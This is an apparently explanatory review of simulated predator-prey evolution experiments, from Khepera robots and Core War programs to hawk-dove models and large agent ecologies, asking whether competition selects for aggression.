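The exception was a set-up in which both robots carried lamps and light sensors in an arena with 13 obstacles. Most of the prey waited until the predator was about 10 centimetres away before fleeing, so the predator had to follow a faster robot. Predators that evolved from scratch against the best of these prey caught it less than 15 per cent of the time in eight of ten runs, while predators that had coevolved with the prey caught it at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten. The task was too hard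 for predators that started from scratch, and nearly all scored zero in the first generation. But even in this set-up, prey evolved alone learned to escape the best predators.

### Progress over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi tried to remove the cause of cycling. Ordinary coevolution keeps mutations that help a predator against the prey it currently meets, even if they make it worse against all others. Simione and Nolfi's "generalist" algorithm removes many of these mutations. It takes 10 robots from a population of 80 and evolves them for 100 generations against 10 selected opponents. It then tests both the new robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, including the 70 that the new robots didn't train against, and keeps the best 80.

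The researchers simulated larger robots in an arena three metres across, again scoring predators for quick captures and prey for delaying them. They adjusted the speeds so that the prey were only slightly faster than the predators, to stop either side from winning outright. Each of the five runs lasted 150,000 generations.

Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators of their own time and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The predators became much better hunters over the run, but their scores against prey of their own time fell because the prey improved faster.

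Historical progress means beating one's ancestors. Simione and Nolfi also looked for what Thomas Miconi calls global progress, which means getting better against opponents in general, including ones never met. Against opponents from the final generation, predators improved significantly until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. The robots' movements also became more complex until about generation 90,000. In a control experiment, an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm without the filter showed no sign of either kind of progress in 150,000 generations.

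Simione and Nolfi also added a cylindrical obstacle that the robots could hide behind, but it made no difference to progress. This is some evidence against Nolfi and Floreano's suggestion that richer environments prevent cycling, though a single cylinder makes an environment only slightly richer.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) later compared four algorithms in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, running each one ten times for 75 billion evaluation steps per run. They then selected a champion predator and a champion prey from each run and tested all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Each score in the table is the average for one method's ten champions. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.

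| Method | How it chooses opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | At random from the best robots of all earlier generations | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | The same, but from an archive of limited size that drops weaker robots | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | At random from an archive that ten separate populations fill together | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Strong current opponents, with regular checks against all 80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

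All four methods led to global progress in the long run. The generalist algorithm made progress in every phase, while robots evolved with the other three sometimes got worse for a while.

Even the best predators did poorly against some prey. One generalist predator was effective against most prey, but it spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. Hunting escalated in these experiments only when the researchers used algorithms they had designed to prevent cycling.

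### Hunting without a score

All these predators were explicitly scored on catching prey. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (Kachler and Miras, 2023) used no such score. It simulated 30 spider-shaped robots built from blocks and motors, starting with 16 prey and 14 predators, in a walled square. The robots could already walk, so only the small network that steered them evolved. The network also set each robot's tag to one of two values, and robots could see a member of the other species only if their tags matched.

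A predator reproduced by catching a prey, and its offspring took over the prey's body. At regular intervals, the predator that had gone longest without a catch died, unless it was close to a prey it could see. The nearest prey then reproduced if it was within a certain distance of the dead predator. A third of new controllers were random instead of inherited, and the rules kept at least seven robots of each species alive.

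In ten runs, 72.5 per cent of successful hunters had inherited controllers, compared with about 66 per cent expected by chance, so selection had slightly improved the predators. They closed in on their prey at 1.95 centimetres per second on average, while the prey moved away at only 0.67. About 65 per cent of the prey that predators caught had inherited controllers, so inheriting a controller hardly protected them. Since the prey had not improved comparably, Kachler and Miras do not claim that the two species coevolved.

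They suspect that the rule for prey reproduction was to blame. It rewarded prey for being near a predator when it died, which could favour prey that were about to be caught as well as those that were good at dodging. The prey also never died of old age, which may have weakened selection further.

The predators had a much clearer rule, which was that they could reproduce only by catching prey. Removing the fitness function therefore did not remove the reward for hunting. This counts as implicit selection, but as evidence about aggression it hardly differs from giving the predator a point for each catch.

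### Programs that fight in Core War

The most recent of these experiments, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), evolved programs instead of robots. The small programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which they share the memory of a simulated computer and the last one running wins. A warrior can kill an opponent by writing an invalid instruction where the opponent will execute it next. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and, in place of random mutation, modified them in ways that might improve their performance.

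The scoring rule rewards both survival and killing. It spreads *N* points evenly over the time steps of a battle between *N* warriors, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's points. In a battle of two, each warrior gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer gets 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, for a total of 1.5, and the victim gets 0.5.

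Kumar and colleagues first evolved separate warriors against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average. They were specialists, much like the robots that Nolfi and Floreano evolved against one fixed champion.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran 96 lineages, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the system evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. Later champions did better against 317 human-written warriors that they had not faced during evolution. Champions from different lineages also came to perform more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics across many runs.

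Cycles occurred here as well, with three champions each beating one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. When new warriors had to face the champions of the last ten rounds instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent. This agrees with the Hall of Fame result. But the old warriors in Core War never changed, so each lineage evolved against its own past champions rather than against an opponent that was also evolving.

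The most successful warriors tended to run many copies of their own process at once. An opponent has to stop every copy to win, so at least part of their success came from being hard to kill. Kumar and colleagues asked the language model for programs that would do well in a fighting game. Selection acted only on those programs, so the model itself did not evolve.

### Do the hunters attack outside the task?

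If aggression means harming another agent, selection clearly produced it in most of these experiments, but the experimenters had made harm the task. The Khepera predators scored only by touching prey, the modular predators reproduced only by catching prey, and the Core War programs scored higher if their opponents died. A predator could not succeed while leaving the prey alone, so the results provide almost no evidence that competition makes machines aggressive when they have other options.

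The prey competed just as hard under the same algorithms and became better at getting away, though they had no means of attack.

It would be more informative to know whether breeding machines to hunt makes them attack even when hunting doesn't raise their score. Such attacks would be a correlated trait, like the fast robots' collisions. None of the studies described here tests for them. The studies test predators against prey from other generations and other runs, but always in the same game with the same scoring.

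A simple test would put an evolved predator in the arena with another predator or a harmless object and count the attacks. The result would be hard to interpret with the original Kheperas. The predator's controller received only short-range sensor readings and the direction of the darkest point in view, so it would probably have driven at any black object of about the right size. This would show that it couldn't tell prey from other things, not that it had a general tendency to attack.

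Core War would allow a cleaner test. Experimenters could give each warrior a fixed number of points for every step it survives, whatever happens to the others. Killing would then help a warrior only if the opponent might otherwise kill it. If warriors that evolved under this rule still attacked opponents that posed no threat, that would be much better evidence that competing to survive is enough to produce aggression.

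## What being hunted selects for

The Khepera prey faced their predators alone, so they could only run, dodge or keep still. Many hunted animals also crowd together. Biologists have suggested that a group may notice predators sooner, spread the risk over more members, fight the predator off or confuse it with too many moving targets. Testing whether any one of these benefits is enough for grouping to evolve would take too many generations with real animals, but a simulation can include one and leave out the rest.

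Like the Kheperas, the prey in the experiments below had no way to attack, so the results can't show that hunted agents prefer escape to fighting back.

### Confusing the predator

In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012), Olson, Hintze and colleagues tested whether predator confusion alone could lead prey to evolve swarming. They made 50 identical prey from one genome and scattered them in a closed arena with one predator, which moved three times as fast as the prey but turned more slowly. The predator attacked any visible prey within 5 units, then had to wait 10 time steps before attacking again.

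Confusion lowered the predator's chance of a catch on each attempt to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of visible prey within 30 units of the target, including the target. The predator always caught a lone prey. If the target had four visible neighbours within that range, the chance fell to one in five, so a catch took five attempts on average, or about 50 steps instead of 10.

The prey genome's score was the number of prey alive at each step, added up over 2,000 steps. The predator's was the number eaten, added up the same way. Neither score depended on how close together the prey stayed. The team evolved both sides for 1,200 generations, with 180 replicates for each version of the rules.

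The prey formed swarms in 70 per cent of the runs with predator confusion. In the runs without it, they never swarmed and spread out as far as they could. An average of 34.7 of the 50 prey survived with confusion and 25.5 without. The swarms attracted more attacks than scattered prey, but more of the attacks failed. The predators adapted by hunting at the edge of the swarm, where they had fewer prey in view.

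The evolved prey ignored the predator, although their sensors could detect it. They reacted only to other prey, mostly by following or circling them.

Swarming also depended on the predator's field of view. When Olson and colleagues narrowed it from 180 degrees to 60 or less, the predator rarely saw more than a few prey at once, and swarming no longer evolved.

### Grouping for one's own safety

The 50 prey in the confusion experiment were clones with a shared score, so it can't show whether joining a swarm benefits an individual that competes with its neighbours. The biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1971 that it can, an idea he called the selfish herd. *A Selfish Herd with a Target* (2024) explains that he assumed prey don't know where a predator will appear. An animal's risk is then proportional to its "domain of danger", the area that is closer to it than to any other animal. Animals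 can shrink this area by moving closer to others, and those that do so form a herd.

Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013), in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, tested this with 250 prey that had different genomes, each scored on how long it survived. After 250 steps without attacks, a simulated predator with no body attacked every four steps until step 1,000 and removed one prey each time.

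About 187 of the 250 prey therefore died regardless of how the group behaved. Crowding together could change which prey died but not how many, yet swarming still evolved. This took more than 5,000 generations when the predator struck at random points and took the nearest prey, but fewer than 1,000 when the predator always came from outside the group. Without attacks, the prey scattered.

This is grouping without cooperation. A prey that moves into the middle doesn't attack or help its neighbours, but it leaves another prey more exposed. In the confusion experiment, swarming reduced the total number of deaths, so the prey did benefit from each other's presence. But swarming doesn't require any prey to give something up or take a risk for the others, which would be much better evidence of cooperation.

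Olson and colleagues also tried attacks that target crowded prey. They had in mind blue whales, which swallow krill from the densest part of a swarm, while crabeater seals feed at its edge. In the simulation, an attack from outside came every 10 steps, and a whale-like attack killed the prey in the most crowded spot along with everything within 30 units. Whale-like attacks every 250 steps weakened selection for swarming, and when they came every 25 steps, the prey did not evolve to swarm at all.

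In a final experiment, the predators had bodies and evolved too. When crowding among the prey lowered the predators' chance of a catch, the prey formed dense swarms within 400 generations. When it didn't, the prey scattered, even after 10,000 generations. Swarming also evolved only when the predators were faster than the prey, because the prey could outrun slower or equally fast ones.

### Four ways to attack a flock

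A more recent study also varied the method of attack, but let evolution choose among several kinds of escape. van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026), in *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, used boids, simulated birds that Craig Reynolds introduced in 1987 and that flock by following three simple rules. The team added three ways to escape. Evolution then set six coefficients between 0 and 1, which determined how strongly each tendency affected a prey's movement:

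- **Alignment:** match the direction and speed of neighbours.
- **Cohesion:** move towards the average position of neighbours.
- **Separation:** keep away from neighbours that are too close.
- **Dodge:** turn sideways, away from the predator's course.
- **Repel:** move directly away from the predator's position.
- **Wiggle:** weave from side to side when a predator is near.

All 100 prey in a simulation had the same six coefficients, and their joint score was the number alive after 2,000 steps. The single predator didn't evolve and was two and a half times as fast as the prey. For each method of attack, the team ran five trials of 30 generations, with 30 simulations per generation.

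| The predator heads for | Surviving prey | What the best prey did |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the visible prey | Nearly all, from the first generation | Turned away from the predator, often loosening the formation |
| The nearest prey | Fewer than 50 at first, later up to about 60 | Mostly held their starting formation |
| A random visible prey | Between these two, with hardly any rise | Mostly held formation, with some avoidance |
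| The prey furthest from the centre | 52 to 91, with a slight rise | Held a looser formation and wiggled |

A predator that aims for the centre of a flock seldom catches anything, because the centre is usually empty space. Prey can survive by getting out of its way and have little need to flock. A predator that picks a random or outlying target often travels a long way and catches other prey only by chance. Against this kind of predator, the prey turned away gently, without the sharp manoeuvres that would have broken up the formation.

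In three of the five trials against the nearest-target predator, the best prey cruised straight ahead in their starting grid and did not react while the predator ate them one by one. The predator could eat several prey at once if they bunched up, and the grid's even spacing prevented this. As van Haren and colleagues point out, the prey were in effect waiting for the simulation to end. They had no clock, but the score counted survivors at step 2,000, so it was enough that the predator took a long time to eat them. In a longer run it would have gone on eating them. The joint score also matters, because individual scoring could reward a prey for swerving away from a predator right behind it, even if this endangered others.

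The evidence that three of the four attacks favour flocking is weaker than the table may suggest. The prey started every simulation in formation, whereas both of Olson's teams scattered theirs at random, so the prey needed to evolve much less to stay together. Only the nearest-target trials showed a clear improvement in survival. Under the other attacks, the coefficients made little difference to the score. A population of 30 can then settle on particular values largely by chance, and separate trials often settled on different ones. The abstract also reports a low repel coefficient under all four attacks, but the detailed results give values between 0.4 and 1 when the predator aimed for the centre.

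### What prey can sense

Predators can also produce flocks when the prey learn instead of evolving. In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour over many attempts to collect more reward. Li, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, gave predators a reward of +1 for touching prey and gave prey −1 for being touched, along with a small penalty for effort. The prey learned to move in groups that faced the same way, while prey trained without predators did not. Flocking became noticeably weaker when Li and colleagues cut the agents' sensing range to a third of the arena's size.

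Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, examined a very similar simulation to find out why the groups form. They found that each prey steers towards the boundary between the predators' territories, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Several prey fleeing to the same boundary end up side by side. Prey retrained without information about which way their neighbours faced still moved as a group, but prey retrained without the relative positions of other agents did not.

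However, flocks can also form without hunting. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026), the agents gathered in groups although each one learned only to search more efficiently for itself, and no reward depended on grouping. Flocking is also not always the best defence. The agents in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) flocked to distract a predator, although they would have received more reward by turning away from it, a simpler policy that the learning algorithms never found.

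### Inherited fear

An animal can't learn from its own death, so a fear of predators is more useful if it is inborn. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, studied how such a fear might evolve, extending their earlier simulation of inherited rewards for food and movement. Every agent inherited four numbers that determined what it found rewarding, but no behaviour. It started life with a random neural network and learned how to act by reinforcement learning. Leaving out some scaling factors, its reward at each step was:

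reward = (food weight × food eaten) + (movement weight × effort) + (prey weight × closeness of the nearest prey) + (predator weight × closeness of the nearest predator)

An agent with a negative predator weight loses reward near predators, so it learns to avoid them. Kanagawa and Doya call this fear, by which they mean only that the weight is negative. A positive prey weight rewards prey for staying near each other, which they call a social reward.

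The simulation had no fitness score. Prey gained one unit of energy per food item, and predators gained 60 per cent of the energy of the prey they ate. Agents spent energy on living and moving. They died when it ran out, and could also die at random, with a risk that rose as they aged or ran low on energy. Agents reproduced without mating, and were likely to do so only when they had about 20 to 30 units of energy for prey, or 240 to 260 for predators. Offspring inherited the parent's four weights with small mutations. The main experiment had five runs of 10.24 million steps, or nearly 500 generations of prey.

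Fear, in the form of negative predator weights, came to dominate among the prey in three of the five runs. Positive weights came to dominate in the other two, where the prey also evolved strong social rewards. Those rewards may have made avoiding predators less necessary.

Both types could live in the same population. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Members of one formed larger groups and mostly had positive predator weights, while members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The solitary lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. By then, the two had coexisted under the same predators for millions of steps.

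The balance shifted when Kanagawa and Doya changed the conditions. Predators with wider mouths, which could catch prey over a larger angle, selected for both more fear and stronger social rewards. More of the prey evolved to avoid each other when food was scarce, presumably because neighbours compete for food. When food was plentiful, most of the prey had positive predator weights. That last result comes from only 5 of 13 runs, because populations often died out in the others, so it describes only populations that survived.

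Together, these studies support only the limited conclusion that hunting can select for grouping, solitary flight or avoidance, depending on how the predator attacks, what each side can sense and how much food there is. "Social" is also too strong a word for a reward that only brings prey close together, since none of these prey shared food or took a risk for another.

### Pitfalls instead of predators

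To check whether any danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that drained 10 units of energy from an agent. In all five runs in which the population survived, the agents evolved a *positive* weight for pitfalls. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, so agents benefited from going near them, and some survived three or four falls. The agents also evolved to avoid each other.

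Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting plays an important part in the evolution of fear. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hunting, because the pitfalls were also less deadly than the predators and, unlike them, constant in number and surrounded by food. Pitfalls that killed at once, with food spread evenly, would make a fairer control.

The predators evolved too. When their mouths were widest, which made them better hunters, most populations evolved a negative food weight, so eating prey lowered a predator's reward. In another run, which Kanagawa and Doya excluded from the comparison, predators with high food and prey weights ate so many prey that they themselves went extinct. The researchers suggest that restraint may keep the supply of prey stable. But a restrained predator shares that benefit with neighbours that eat more, which would seem to do better in the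 short run. Perhaps wide-mouthed predators instead caught enough prey by bumping into them and needed no extra reward for eating. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

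## When attack pays in simulated worlds

In the hunting experiments, only the predator could attack, and it had no other way to succeed. To test whether competition itself makes agents aggressive, researchers need a world where any agent can attack, none has to, and there is other food to live on. They have built several since the early 1990s, and the results depend heavily on how much an attacker loses and gains. The simplest model of these gains and losses is a game from biology.

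### The hawk–dove game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits the hawk-dove game to "The Logic of Animal Conflict", a paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price. In the game, two animals want the same resource, which is worth V extra offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and loses C if hurt. A "dove" never fights and gives way if the other attacks.

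- **Two hawks** fight. Each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.
- **A hawk and a dove** don't fight. The hawk takes V and the dove gets 0.
- **Two doves** share the resource and get V/2 each.

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. If animals meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- hawk: *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V
- dove: (1 − *p*)V/2

When hawks are rare, they nearly always meet doves and do about twice as well as the doves, but as they become common, they mostly meet and injure each other. The mix stops changing when both types have the same average payoff. Setting the two averages equal and simplifying gives V − *p*C = 0, so the share of hawks is *p* = V/C. This share is stable because any extra hawks would do worse than the doves and decline again.

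When the prize (V) is worth 2 and an injury (C) subtracts 10, hawks settle at 20 per cent of the population. If the prize rises to 6, they settle at 60 per cent. Fights, which need two hawks, rise from 4 to 36 per cent of meetings. The animals' average payoff rises only from 0.8 to 1.2, whereas in a population of doves it would rise from 1 to 3.

If V is at least as large as C, everyone ends up fighting, because a hawk does no worse than a dove against other hawks and much better against doves. With V = 12 and C = 10, each member of an all-hawk population averages 1, although each would average 6 if they were all doves. Selection can't bring the doves back, because a single dove among hawks gets nothing.

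The same process of selection therefore produces 20, 60 or 100 per cent hawks, depending only on the prices.

Biologists often add a third type, the "bourgeois", which fights for a resource it already holds and gives way if the other animal holds it. Suppose each animal is the holder in half of its meetings, with V = 6 and C = 10. Two bourgeois animals never fight, and each averages 3. A hawk that enters this population gets 6 when it is the holder and −2 when it is the intruder, so it averages 2. A dove averages 1.5. Neither can spread, so a bourgeois population resists hawks while averaging as much as a population made up only of doves.

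### Parasites and cannibals

In the game, animals have two or three ready-made behaviours with known payoffs. In a simulated world, the experimenter writes more basic rules, about energy or memory for example. These rules determine the payoffs, which the experimenter may not foresee.

Tom Ray's Tierra was a world of self-copying programs, a forerunner of Avida. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, recount that Ray stopped programs from writing outside their own stretch of memory, so they could not kill by overwriting one another, as warriors in Core War do. The only pressure was to copy quickly. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so genomes shrank. Then some programs, which Ray called parasites, shrank further by running their neighbours' copying code.

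Tierra had no instruction for parasitism. Ray had stopped programs from writing to a neighbour's memory but not from running the code stored there, and parasites evolved to exploit this gap. They are a fair example of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect where nobody controls reproduction, but a weaker example of aggression. The host kept its code and could go on copying itself, so the main harm to it was extra competition for space. Parasites in the later Avida do more damage because they run on processor time taken from their hosts, but the experimenters built this theft into the rules.

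Agents killed one another in Polyworld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger described in 1994. They had neural networks and simple vision, and they could move, eat, mate and fight. A dead agent became food. In one early population, agents evolved that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals". They barely moved, stayed together, mated, and killed and ate their offspring.

The usual explanation is that parents used no energy to produce a child, but the child was born with energy of its own. Suppose a newborn carries 50 units and killing it takes 5. A parent that eats its child then gains 45 units. If the parents have to supply the 50 units themselves, producing and eating a child loses them 5.

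No score rewarded killing, so the cannibals show that aggression can evolve without such a reward. But they lived on energy that the simulation created from nothing at each birth. They couldn't have survived this way if newborns' energy had come from their parents.

### Raiders, doves and defenders of territory

*Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (Turchin and Burtsev, 2006) tested whether hawks and doves would evolve without being programmed in. Game theory usually starts from a short list of strategies, but these agents had only senses, elementary actions and a neural network connecting the two. An agent that divided gave half of its energy to its offspring.

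The Panda's Thumb's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) describes the world as a grid of 30 by 30 cells with its edges joined, so that an agent leaving on one side came back on the other. Each cell received a fixed amount of food at regular intervals, and any number of agents could share a cell. An agent could detect food and other agents in its own cell and in the cells ahead, to the left and to the right, but not behind it. It could also detect how much energy it had left. Every action except eating used energy.

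The first agents ate if there was food in their cell, moved forward if there was food ahead, and otherwise divided. All other connections in the network had a weight of zero, so these agents never attacked. An attack took energy from the victim. For attacking to evolve, a mutation first had to link some sense to the attack action, and that link then had to benefit the agent.

When agents couldn't tell relatives from strangers, the three types from game theory evolved. Hawks crossed into other cells to rob the agents there. Doves never attacked and fled when they saw another agent. Bourgeois agents stayed in their cell, attacked anyone who came in and ignored their neighbours. When there was too little food to support an agent that stayed put, only hawks and doves evolved. Above that level, bourgeois agents came to dominate. Judging from the game's payoffs, this is probably because they fight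 only intruders and so avoid most of the losses that hawks inflict on each other.

In a second set of runs the agents could recognise kin. Each carried a marker of ten numbers, inherited from its parent, and could sense how far another agent's marker was from its own. Three new strategies evolved:

- **Cooperative doves** left a cell that held relatives, so as not to compete with them for food, and ignored strangers.
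- **Ravens** also made way for relatives but attacked strangers.
- **Starlings** lived together in one cell with their relatives and attacked intruders as a group, like the birds that mob an owl.

Starlings, like the bourgeois agents, needed rich cells, because several of them had to live off one. Ravens could manage with less.

Turchin and Burtsev present these results as evidence about cooperation, and the agents' restraint towards relatives fits Hamilton's rule, a formula for when natural selection favours helping kin. But ravens and starlings still attacked when they could recognise relatives, choosing strangers as their targets. Starlings are the clearest case of aggression continuing alongside cooperation, since they cooperated by fighting.

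Packs that hunt together never appeared. According to The Panda's Thumb, this is likely because the agents had no action that would let them travel as a group. Agents can evolve only the behaviors, violent or otherwise, that their available actions allow.

These runs are good evidence that aggression evolves without a fitness score or energy created from nothing, and equally good evidence that it doesn't have to take over. Doves evolved in the same world as hawks, under the same selection, and agents that fought only at home won when there was enough food.

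### Fighting when food is plentiful

Zavertanyy and Makarenko (2016), in *Aggressive and Peaceful Behavior in Multiagent Systems on Cellular Space*, rebuilt the model with some changes and found that hungry agents fought less. In their version, each cell held only one agent, and an attack's chance of success depended on the energy of both attacker and victim. A successful attacker consumed the victim and gained all its energy. Every action used energy.

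The researchers classified each agent by whether it rested, fled, attacked or divided in six imaginary situations. In each, the agent had little, half or nearly all of the energy it could store, and either a relative or a stranger was nearby. An agent classed as a raven attacks the stranger at all three energy levels and never attacks the relative.

When little food came in, peaceful strategies prevailed for long periods. The agents rested, moved away from relatives or fled from strangers. One population stayed peaceful for 7.4 million time steps before it turned aggressive. With more food, nearly all strategies included attack, and peaceful ones no longer lasted. With abundant food, agents filled the grid and one strategy rarely replaced another. The share of aggressive strategies followed a similar pattern in the original model.

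The hawk–dove game offers a plausible explanation. Where food is plentiful, a victim carries more energy, so V, the value of the prize, is larger. A crowded grid also puts more victims within reach. In a poor, sparsely populated world, an attacker spends energy for a small gain and may not find a victim. Zavertanyy and Makarenko didn't measure the value of a victim, so this is only an interpretation.

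Two details of the set-up also make the result look stronger than it is. The researchers counted a strategy as aggressive if it attacked in even one of the six situations, so an agent that attacks strangers only when nearly full is in the same class as a raven. They also switched off cooperative defence, in which a victim's relatives could make an attack less likely to succeed, so raiding was safer in these runs than in the full model.

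The relation between food and fighting isn't a general law either. *Coevolution of competing systems* (2009) models groups that compete for a resource by releasing inhibitors that impair other groups. In the model, selection for aggression disappears as the supply of the resource approaches a certain level. All-out, one-sided attack benefits only the less organised groups. Once a group is steadily producing inhibitors, only a large disturbance can make it stop, so a population's level of aggression may depend on its past as well as on current conditions.

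Fighting can harm the population even where it benefits the individual. When Zavertanyy and Makarenko removed the agents' ability to attack, the number of agents rose in direct proportion to the food supply. With attack and kin recognition, the population reached the same size only when food was plentiful. In *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies*, Stephen Younger (2005) simulated a society of 100 agents that foraged, shared, stole and mated around five sources of food. He found that violence and revenge made the population less likely to survive.

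### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

A 30-by-30 grid is small, and the networks in these models had a single layer, so raiding might occur only among very simple agents in very small worlds. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Its biggest world had over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of about 22,000 weights. The agents had no memory, reward or fitness score. Networks changed only through reproduction, when the offspring received a copy of the parent's network with small random changes to the weights.

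An agent needed three things to live:

- **Water** ran downhill and collected in low places.
- **Energy** grew slowly on any biomass that lay free on the ground, and agents used it up by acting.
- **Biomass** was the material of bodies. Its total amount never changed, and an agent had to collect a surplus before it could reproduce.

At each step an agent chose one of nine actions. It could rest, turn left, turn right, move forward, eat any of the three resources, reproduce or attack. An attack killed every agent in the three-by-three block of cells directly in front. A dead agent's resources fell where it had stood, and any agent, including the killer, could move there and eat them.

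Attacking therefore carries little penalty. It uses a little energy and water, as all actions do, and takes up a turn, but the attack itself can't injure the attacker. The possible gain is large, since agents that could see held about 37 per cent of all biomass in their bodies in the worlds with attack. The rules did close the Polyworld loophole, because a child's resources came out of its parent's. The simulation also placed the child behind the parent, where the parent couldn't hit it without turning round.

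### A beach without attack

Bejjani and colleagues ran one set of experiments with attack disabled, in a world with sea on one side and dry land on the other. Agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back to the water and died, leaving their biomass on the beach. In many runs this drained the sea of biomass until the population collapsed.

Some populations escaped by evolving what the researchers call mining: walking inland, eating the deposits and returning to the water. Mining depended almost entirely on whether the agents had an internal compass. It appeared in 17 of 20 runs with a compass, across five sizes of world, compared with 1 of 20 without.

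The size of the world also mattered. To test whether a large world gives different results from many small ones, the researchers compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and starting number of agents the same. With a compass, mining evolved in all of the large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones. In the small ones it evolved unreliably, and many populations died out.

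In these runs, competition for a limited food supply produced long-distance foraging, and starvation could wipe out the population. Because the researchers disabled attack, the runs provide no evidence either way about aggression. They also can't serve as a control for the runs with attack, which took place in a different world, an ocean that covered the whole map. The researchers didn't run the ocean world with attack disabled. The closest substitute is a set of runs with weaker attacks.

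### What vision changed

In the ocean, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see the seven-by-seven patch of cells around them with blind agents that could sense only their own cell. All the agents had a compass and could attack. Each row of the table gives averages over four runs.

| Cells per side | Vision | Population | Steps spent attacking | Kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
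| 1,024 | Yes | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,024 | No | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 | Yes | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 512 | No | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 | Yes | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 |
| 256 | No | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 | Yes | 1,092 | 1.1% | 0.78 |
| 128 | No | 848 | 14.8% | 0.85 |

(The 14.8 per cent in the last row comes from one population that died out and attacked on 56 per cent of steps on average. The other three averaged 1.1 per cent.)

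The researchers do not say how many runs produced predation, but agents killed regularly in all 16 runs in which they had vision. They attacked on 1.0 to 1.6 per cent of steps and made 0.71 to 0.79 kills per attack.

With an attack rate of 1.5 per cent and 0.75 kills per attack, about 11 of every 1,000 agents died by attack at each step. At that rate, an agent would last about 90 steps on average before another agent killed it. The same rough calculation gives about 17 deaths per 1,000 for the blind agents in the 512-cell world. Vision made attacks more accurate, but the average agent was less likely to be killed by one at each step.

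The attack rate is also well below its starting point. The first generation's networks are random, so about one in nine of their actions, or 11 per cent, should be an attack. Selection in the worlds with vision cut this to about an eighth of that rate. The agents still attacked, but they stopped wasting turns on attacks that would probably hit nobody.

Bejjani and colleagues read the fewer, more accurate attacks as a sign of specialised predation. Crowding probably explains part of the accuracy. In the 512-cell world, 16,345 agents shared 262,144 cells. If they were spread evenly, nine random cells would contain 0.56 agents on average, so an attack in a random direction would average 0.56 kills. Agents with vision averaged 0.75. There were fewer blind agents, so chance alone would give them 0.25 kills per attack, and they made 0.38. On these figures, agents with vision aimed better than chance,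 but by much less than comparing 0.75 with 0.38 suggests.

This estimate also has a weakness, because the agents were not spread evenly. Blind agents tended to cluster in the corners of the map, where a single attack could kill several, and two blind populations averaged more than one kill per attack. Agents with vision almost never clustered and may have learned over the generations to keep apart, which would have made them harder to kill.

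Better evidence of aiming comes from runs in which the researchers varied how far the agents could see. With a view of only three by three cells, agents behaved much like blind ones. A view of nine by nine cells was no better than seven by seven, probably because an agent without a memory can't do much about something it sees four cells away.

World size had little effect on how agents with vision attacked. The gap between them and the blind agents widened in larger worlds mainly because the blind agents attacked and missed more often there. A large world was important for mining, which takes a series of well-directed moves, but killing takes only one such move and was just as common in the smallest world.

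The measurements also don't show why killing benefited the killer. A killer could eat what its victim left, which is ordinary predation, or it could gain by removing a competitor from a patch of food, even if it never touched the body. The number of kills is the same either way. A simulation in which bodies left nothing behind could separate the two explanations, because killing would then help only by removing competitors.

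### Weaker attacks

An agent in this world has at most 10 health points, and a normal attack removes all 10. In the 256-cell ocean, Bejjani and colleagues also tried attacks that removed 5 points or 2.5, with four runs for each strength. Everything else stayed the same, including the attack action.

When attacks were reduced to half strength, they became much less common and each one killed fewer agents, partly because a healthy adult could now survive the first blow. A newborn, which starts with 5 points, still could not. Agents spent more of their time moving and eating, and the populations grew larger, although agents could have compensated for the weaker attacks by attacking twice as often. Reducing attacks to quarter strength increased these changes only slightly.

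The researchers explain that an attack which needs repeating is less useful, so selection favours it less. In hawk–dove terms, they lowered the return on each attack. The attacker has to use a second turn, and the victim can leave or strike back before then.

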